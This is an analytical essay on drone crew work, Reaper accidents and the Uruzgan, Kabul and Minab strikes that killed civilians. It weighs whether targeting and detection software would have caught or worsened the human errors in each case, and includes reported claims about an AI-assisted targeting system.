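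### Many people, one death

For *24/7* (2018), Elish did fourteen months of fieldwork between 2010 and 2015 with people in the United States who carried out, planned or assessed Air Force drone operations. Elish treats these operations as work distributed among many people. Asaro's *The Labor of Surveillance and Bureaucratized Killing* examines how such work changes the way operators experience surveillance and killing.

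If a crew destroys the white pick-up and the men in it turn out to be farmers, the analyst who reported rockets can say the report was only an assessment. The commander can say the approval relied on the crew, and the pilot and sensor operator can say they followed a lawful order. All of them may be right. Sharing the work can give four people a chance to spot the mistake, but it can also lead each to assume that somebody else has checked. Fieldwork can reveal both patterns but can't measure how often each occurs.

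Rank affects whether people speak up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes the loss of a Reaper in September 2023, when an overbearing supervisor made an inexperienced pilot's errors worse. Those errors were in flying the aircraft, but a junior sensor operator who doubts a target could face the same pressure from a supervisor or a distant commander.

Automation would probably add people to the chain of responsibility. In *(Dis)Placed Workers* (2018), Elish argues that new technology tends to hide and rearrange human work more than remove it. With detection software, somebody still has to label the training pictures, decide what counts as a weapon and set the confidence level that triggers an alert. These people could contribute to the farmers' deaths without knowing the strike had happened. The crew would be much easier to identify and blame. Elish coined the term "moral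 crumple zone" for this problem.

### Taking over at the wrong moment

Accident reports provide the most precise record of crews at work, because the aircraft logs events to the second. In February 2024, a Reaper crashed in Africa after its pilot failed to take over properly from the automatic take-off system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* reports that the system was running the engine at full power while the pilot's throttle was still at idle. The pilot had missed the checklist step of moving the throttle to full.

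The mistake had no effect until the pilot switched the system off, 21 seconds after take-off. The engine then followed the throttle and lost power. The sensor operator asked why the aircraft was climbing so slowly, then wrongly suspected a mechanical fault. The pilot took 22 seconds to start raising the throttle and commanded full power only one second before impact, when the engine was still near idle. A simulator test indicated that correcting the mistake within 18 seconds would probably have saved the aircraft.

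Investigators blamed the pilot. They also noted that switching the system off at a higher altitude would have left more time to recover, and that crews from this squadron were used to switching it off early because of the airspace around their home base. The crash can support either side of the argument about automation, because the automatic system hid the pilot's error but would have kept the aircraft climbing if the pilot had left it on. Software that kept the system on until the throttle matched the engine would probably have prevented the crash.

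Crews can also concentrate on the wrong problem. In July 2022, a Reaper developed control faults over Romania and crashed. According to Air Force Times' *Pilot error blamed for July 2022 crash of Air Force Reaper* (2023), investigators mainly blamed the crew's poor basic flying and "channelized attention," which means fixing on one thing and neglecting the rest.

Automation sometimes responds wrongly to a sensor reading. *Confused Predator*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes an aircraft that had lost engine coolant, which left a temperature sensor exposed to the air. The computer responded as if the engine were starting from cold, overriding the pilot's commands and feeding the engine more fuel. The crew had to bring the Predator down in the sea.

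### The forced landing of August 2025

On 31 August 2025, a Reaper's engine failed while a crew in South Dakota was flying the aircraft back to base after a 19-hour mission in the Middle East. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, signed in August 2026, concludes that a worn wire in the fuel control unit probably caused a valve to close and cut off the fuel.

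The pilot at the controls was an officer who had been supervising the shift from another room and had taken over so that the regular pilot could go to the toilet.

| Time (UTC) | What the aircraft did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:45 | Lost engine power | The pilot began the emergency steps |
| 14:03:50 | Tried to restart the engine | The crew worked through the checklist; the regular pilot returned to observe |
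| 14:09:31 | Tried a second restart | Another observer arrived soon afterwards |
| 14:10:36 | Kept descending | The crew tried a manual restart |
| Later in the descent | Lost its data link below 2,000 feet | The crew tried another restart, chose a landing site and prepared to land |

White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, reports that the crew flew for nearly ten minutes without power. The automation was useful, making its first restart attempt within seconds, and a separate anti-stall system activated twice when the aircraft flew dangerously slowly. But the automation could not repair the wire, and people had to decide what to do with an armed aircraft that was coming down. A liaison officer told the crew to aim for a soft landing, and they changed the landing site several times to find flat ground away from populated areas. The landing gear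 collapsed on impact, but nobody was hurt. American forces removed the sensitive equipment and destroyed the wreck.

The investigators listed "Automated System Created a Hazardous Condition" as a relevant human factor. They gave only its standard definition, but it probably refers to the valve that closed without a command. They also listed inadequate planning or briefing and inadequate guidance. Nobody had told the crew that this was the aircraft's first flight with a replacement engine, and the rules did not require a test flight after the engine change.

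At least six people dealt with this one aircraft: the two at the controls, the regular pilot, another observer, the acting supervisor and the liaison officer. One of the observers took over the radio calls to air traffic control so that the crew could concentrate. If the same crew had been flying three Reapers, somebody would also have had to take over the other two aircraft at once.

A relief pilot was also at the controls during a similar emergency in December 2024. According to Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025), the original pilot had just returned to take over when the engine lost all power within a second. The relief pilot stayed in the seat. The crew switched workstations in case the control station was at fault, but the propeller had come loose from the engine, and the aircraft hit the sea 23 minutes later. Investigators found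 no crew error.

These two cases show that a pilot may face an emergency just after sitting down or just before leaving. Neither change of pilot caused the failure, and two cases are too few to show that changeovers are especially dangerous.

Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, looked for recurring patterns of error in all 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents that the Air Force recorded from 1997 to 2005. Such records leave a large gap for anyone studying targeting, because they cover damaged or endangered aircraft and exclude cases in which a Reaper flies safely but destroys the wrong target.

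### Which burdens software could lift

The crew studies mostly describe work without onboard detection software. The Nellis research dates from 2005 and 2006, and the two main distress surveys date from 2010 and 2012. *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) covers 2016 and 2017. The Agile Condor computer first flew on a Reaper in 2020. New software takes time to reach squadrons, and studying the crews who use it is slow because researchers must follow security rules and get commanders' permission.

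Some findings should still hold if software changes the crews' tasks. People will still be sleepy at four in the morning whether they are searching video or checking alerts, staff shortages will still mean fewer days off, and a pilot who takes over suddenly will still need time to understand what the aircraft is doing. The figures for boredom and distress are less likely to hold, because they depend on the tasks that would change.

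Automation already handles much of the routine flying, such as landing and holding a steady orbit, and detection software could spare crews many hours of watching empty roads. Whether crews would be less tired depends on how the Air Force uses the time saved. If software had let each Nellis crew handle two aircraft, the squadron's 6.8 crews per station would have been equivalent to 13.6, above the requirement of 12. Commanders could then have given crews more rest, or used the same exhausted crews to fly twice as many patrols.

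The remaining work could be harder. A crew that now watches one road might see one ambiguous truck in a night. With software and three more aircraft, it might see four. The crew would be less bored, but it would have to judge the behaviour of four times as many people while knowing less about each. None of the surveys has measured how a year of such nights would affect a crew's health or its readiness to question a target.

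## Investigations of strikes that killed civilians

Investigations of strikes that killed civilians record whether the crew identified its target correctly, because investigators have to explain the deaths. Most studies of crews at work do not record this. Two strikes in Afghanistan are documented in enough detail to trace an error from one person to the next. In Uruzgan in 2010, a Predator crew's reports led helicopters to attack a civilian convoy. In Kabul in 2021, a Reaper killed an aid worker and nine members of his family. There is no public evidence that software picked the target in either case, so both show how people make mistakes without it. A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 had a different cause and may have involved AI.

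### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

A dozen American special operations soldiers landed by helicopter near the village of Khod before dawn to search it for insurgents. The captain in charge had strike authority. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, an AC-130 gunship, a Predator and two Kiowa attack helicopters were in the area to protect the soldiers.

At about 5 a.m. the gunship's crew saw a pick-up and an SUV converge five miles north of the soldiers. At 5:08 two drivers flashed their headlights, and the Americans began to suspect the travellers. The Americans had some reason to be nervous, because insurgents had killed a soldier in an attack on another special operations unit in the district a year earlier.

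Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the next minutes from the military's investigation file. At 5:31 the gunship's commander warned that the aircraft could stay only five more minutes unless the soldiers gave it something to attack. The captain thought the vehicles were still too far away, so he decided to wait. The soldiers' air controller was also keen to attack, but said "We really need PID", meaning positive identification. After the gunship left at 5:34, the Predator's pilot told the crew, "All right, so it's us."

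The Pentagon released the file in May 2011, and it is available in the American Civil Liberties Union's *Uruzgan Investigation* (2011). The most important contrary evidence came from video analysts in Florida, who were watching the same feed and reported at least one child. In the crew's recorded conversation, the Predator's sensor operator did not believe them, and the pilot complained that they were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot relayed the sighting to the soldiers as two "possible" children. About two hours later the crew was calling them adolescents. The captain then decided that the convoy met the standard for positive identification, citing apparent weapons, the number of men of fighting age and intercepted radio traffic.

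The vehicles later turned away from the soldiers, but the attack went ahead. Stars and Stripes reports that the Americans had tracked the convoy for about three and a half hours when the helicopters opened fire with missiles and rockets, which puts the attack at around 8:40. After the first salvo, the crews saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present, and stopped firing.

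The three vehicles were carrying about 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The exact number of dead is still uncertain, though Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* counts 23 compensation payments to families. It also reports that several military observers who saw the explosions on the live video first thought the vehicles had hit a roadside bomb, so they didn't know that an attack was under way.

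Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, found that the Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. He also blamed command posts in Afghanistan. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, the command posts failed to give the captain evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat, and commanders then took nearly 12 hours to report "ample evidence" of civilian casualties. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander, punished six officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The US Air Force (2010) stressed that ground forces and operations centres, as well as the drone crew, had problems with communication, experience and decision-making.

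The main failure came at the *fix* step, where the crew had to establish who was in the vehicles. It also affected the *target* step, because the captain could not see what the analysts saw and had to decide from other people's descriptions. The analysts correctly reported children, but the captain heard this only after the crew had doubted the report and softened it. Each change of wording was small and probably felt like reasonable caution, but the crew applied that caution only to the children, although the evidence of rifles was just as uncertain.

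### Kabul, 29 August 2021

General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the Kabul attack a "righteous strike", according to Common Dreams' *Investigations of US Drone Attack That Killed 10 Afghans Find No Evidence* (2021). The military said it had destroyed a car that carried explosives and threatened Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and 169 Afghans three days earlier.

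The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old who worked for a California-based food charity. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), the operation began with intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla with explosives in a package. A strike cell in Qatar, assigned to stop attacks on the evacuation, singled out Ahmadi's white Corolla and watched it for about eight hours. The Intercept (2021) notes that Corollas are common on Afghan roads and that the watchers also appear to have treated a laptop bag as grounds for suspicion. They mistook the water containers he was carrying for explosives, Common Dreams reports.

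Janes reports that Major General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, approved the strike. The Reaper fired a Hellfire missile at the car outside Ahmadi's home. The dead included seven children, the youngest of whom was two, according to CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, later reviewed the strike. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said found evidence of a child on the video two minutes before the strike. That is much longer than a Hellfire's flight, so the crew could have held fire if anyone had noticed the child. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Said attributed the deaths to confirmation bias, poor communication and a heightened threat, and called the strike "an honest mistake".

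The errors in Kabul began at the *find* and *fix* steps, when the cell linked a vague description to the wrong man, Ahmadi. People inside the Uruzgan operation had seen the evidence that should have stopped that attack, but the best evidence about Ahmadi was outside the Kabul operation. His employer could have explained the laptop, the stops and the water, but the watchers didn't know who Ahmadi was, so they had nobody to ask. More video could not have shown whether he was a threat, because a full water container looks the same from the air whatever the driver intends.

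The failure at the *engage* step was different, because the sign of a child was visible on the screen. The *assess* step also failed, since press investigations exposed the mistake and the military's first assessment did not. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, citing The New York Times, reports that officials admitted the ten civilian deaths only a week after the newspaper published its inquiry.

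In the Kabul case, Said found no violation of the law of war, and nobody faced punishment. Human Rights Watch (2021) disagreed, arguing that press reports gave compelling evidence that the strike team had not taken every feasible precaution. If it accepted Said's finding, an air force that counted only legal violations as errors would record none for Kabul. Holder (2022) uses the Uruzgan strike to criticize a similar assumption, that protecting civilians mainly means reducing violations and that any harm from a lawful attack is regrettable but acceptable.

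### How a long watch can strengthen a mistake

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and remember evidence that fits what one already believes, and to explain away the rest. Both strikes fit this description. The Predator crew doubted that children were present but not that there were rifles, and the Kabul cell interpreted ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing.

It is tempting to think that watching for longer protects against this. A simple calculation shows why it may not. Suppose an innocent driver has a 10% chance in any given hour of doing something that looks suspicious from the air, such as loading containers. The chance that he does so at least once in eight hours is

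**1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%**

If observers count only what looks suspicious, an innocent driver will probably look guilty by the end of the shift. To learn anything from the extra hours of surveillance, they would also have to count behaviour that fits an innocent explanation and consider how many other drivers did the same things that day.

According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, Said concluded that the compressed eight-hour timeline made it hard to do the careful analysis that catches a mistaken identity. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said the strike was not rushed. They may both be right if the cell had enough time to watch Ahmadi but not enough to find out who he was.

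Just Security found Said's recommendations on confirmation bias vague. A concrete recommendation would be to assign one team member to argue that the target is innocent, with the authority to demand an answer before the weapon is released.

### Would automation have caught the errors?

The answers below are inferences. Nobody has tested how modern software would have performed in either strike, and the public files do not include video good enough for such a test. The table lists each error separately because the same software could catch one and worsen another.

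| Error | Step | Who or what held contrary information | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan: the crew played down the children | Fix | Analysts in Florida | Could catch it, if the alert also reached the captain |
| Uruzgan: the captain took the men for fighters | Fix, target | Command posts | Leave it or make it worse |
| Uruzgan: the attack went ahead after the convoy turned away | Target | Anyone following the route | Could catch it |
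| Kabul: the cell chose the wrong Corolla | Find, fix | Ahmadi's employer | Probably make it worse |
| Kabul: the cell took water for explosives | Fix | Ahmadi's employer | Leave it |
| Kabul: nobody noticed the child | Engage | The video | Could catch it |
| Both: commanders were slow to recognise civilian deaths | Assess | Survivors; in Uruzgan, also the video | Mostly leave it |

The failure to notice the child in Kabul is the strongest argument for detection software. People concentrating on a car may overlook a small figure at the edge of the picture, but a detector examines every part of every frame. It would still need a clear enough view, and someone who could stop the attack would have to receive its alert within two minutes.

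In Uruzgan, the analysts had already correctly identified children, which is what detection software would have been used to do. A sensor operator who dismissed trained colleagues might well have dismissed a software detection too. A label such as "child, 55%" could even have supported the crew's view that the sighting was doubtful. Software would have helped more by sending the analysts' original report and the still image straight to the captain, which requires a shared display but no image recognition.

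Tracking software could easily have detected the convoy's change of direction by calculating its distance to the soldiers every few seconds, and could have warned the captain when the vehicles began to move away. The warning would have weakened the case that the travellers were about to attack, though it would not have proved them harmless, since fighters can also turn around. Tracking software would not have helped Ahmadi, because the cell never lost the car it had chosen to follow that day.

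Software that searched for suspicious Corollas could have made errors like the one in Kabul more common. If 1,000 innocent drivers each had a 57% chance of doing something suspicious in eight hours, software that flagged every driver who did so would flag about 570 of them. The same software could be useful if it reported the total, because a strike cell that learned that 570 white Corollas had behaved like Ahmadi's would have had good reason to doubt its evidence.

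A camera can't show whether a closed container holds water or explosives. Just Security compares the Kabul strike with an Israeli strike in Lebanon in November 2023 that killed a grandmother and three granddaughters. The Lebanon strike hit the family's car after they had loaded supplies into it. It isn't known whether AI played a part in that strike. The comparison shows how easily loading a car can look hostile, and a model trained on past military judgements of such scenes could learn to make the same mistake.

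Recommendation software would probably have done the most harm in Uruzgan. It would have combined the same reports of rifles, count of men and radio traffic that persuaded the captain into a single score. He might then have trusted the score as a second opinion, although it would have been based on what people had already reported. This would have combined confirmation bias with automation bias.

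### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first morning of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that staff choose before launch, so the strike did not result from a drone crew misreading video. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, that between 170 and 264 pupils were there and that at least 165 people died. Other counts of the dead range from 157, in a UN mission's report, to at least 175.

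A preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran and that old intelligence was the cause. The school's building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. *Technological Warfare and The Human Cost* (Abdallah, 2026) reports that a New York Times visual investigation found a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, so the target data was about ten years or more out of date. When The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* described the inquiry in March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command.

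The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a July CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike.

The role of AI is less clear. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used the language model Claude through the Maven Smart System during the campaign. In March, Democratic lawmakers asked the defense secretary whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. The retired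 general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, but his belief is weak evidence. By then the Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry, although senators had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

Even if Bloomberg is right, the recommendation could have accurately reproduced an error in the record. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that harm comes from the way armed forces build AI into procedures that depend on incomplete or outdated data, and not only from the AI's error rate. The Minab strike fits that argument well. Unless somebody checks the age of the records, a system that ranks targets faster will also pass old errors to the commander sooner.

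The pace of the campaign probably made people less willing to re-verify targets, but the work may have been possible. If each target took half an hour, 50 analysts could have re-verified 1,000 targets in ten hours. Staff had years to prepare for this war. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). More checking should help, but CNN's account also suggests a simpler fix. The platform could block any target that no one has confirmed within a set period, unless a named senior officer approves an exception. This would offer much more protection than an alert that a hurried official can dismiss.

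A Reaper might have prevented the Minab strike. An hour of video on a school morning would probably have shown children arriving, and a crew would have needed little skill to interpret it. In Kabul, however, a crew had a Reaper overhead and still failed to notice a child.

### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that holds hearings but does not write laws, took evidence on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn told the commission that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendation. Mysyshyn also doubted that someone supervising several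 systems could spot a wrong recommendation before it did harm, and said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

The Afghan strikes support the point about information more than the point about time. The captain in Uruzgan had over three hours and the cell in Kabul had eight, and neither was under time pressure from an AI system. The strongest evidence about time is in Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), which cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate each target from a list of 37,000. That is too little time to establish what the Kabul cell failed to establish about Ahmadi in eight hours. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

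Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which the commission added to its record, calls on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the kill chain altogether. Such a ban would prevent software from multiplying doubtful targets. It could also rule out the detector that might have noticed the child in Kabul, unless it exempted tools that can only stop an attack.

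The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, none of whom represented the Pentagon. The military has publicly answered such criticism with Admiral Cooper's assurance in March that people always make the final decision and that AI turns hours of work into seconds. People also made the final decision in the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes. Cooper's assurance addresses the fear that a machine will attack by itself, but not the question of what the person deciding will know.

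### The strikes that nobody investigates

These cases make people look worse at targeting than they are. A strike that kills civilians may lead to an inquiry, but a crew that recognises a family and holds fire usually produces no report. In the Uruzgan case, the captain declined at 5:31 to let the gunship attack the convoy, a decision that is on record only because the convoy was later attacked.

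Many failures go unrecorded. The Kabul strike drew unusual attention because reporters could reach the house within a day. A critic quoted by Common Dreams said confirmation bias had been deadly in this case and asked how many other people the military had killed unjustly over the years. Nobody can work out that number, or an error rate for drone crews, from the published investigations.

The Pentagon's capacity to collect better records has been in doubt. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the Trump administration tried to close the civilian protection centre that Congress had required the military to create. Amnesty International USA's *Inspector General’s Report Finds Pentagon Is Violating U.S. Law* (2026) argues that an official review in May confirmed that safeguards were being dismantled more widely.

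Investigations of strikes that killed civilians leave out the cases in which crews recognised civilians and did not strike. This omission matters most when someone proposes software as a remedy. Suppose crews consider attacking 100 groups of civilians, recognise 95 of them as civilians and strike the other five. Investigators study those five strikes and find a human error in each. Software that would have prevented four of them looks like a great improvement, even if it would have missed ten of the 95 groups that crews recognised. If the air force replaced the crews' judgement with that software, it would strike 11 groups instead of five.

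If either the crews or the software could stop an attack, only one group would die. This assumes the crews would still recognise the same 95 groups after months of working beside software that is usually right.
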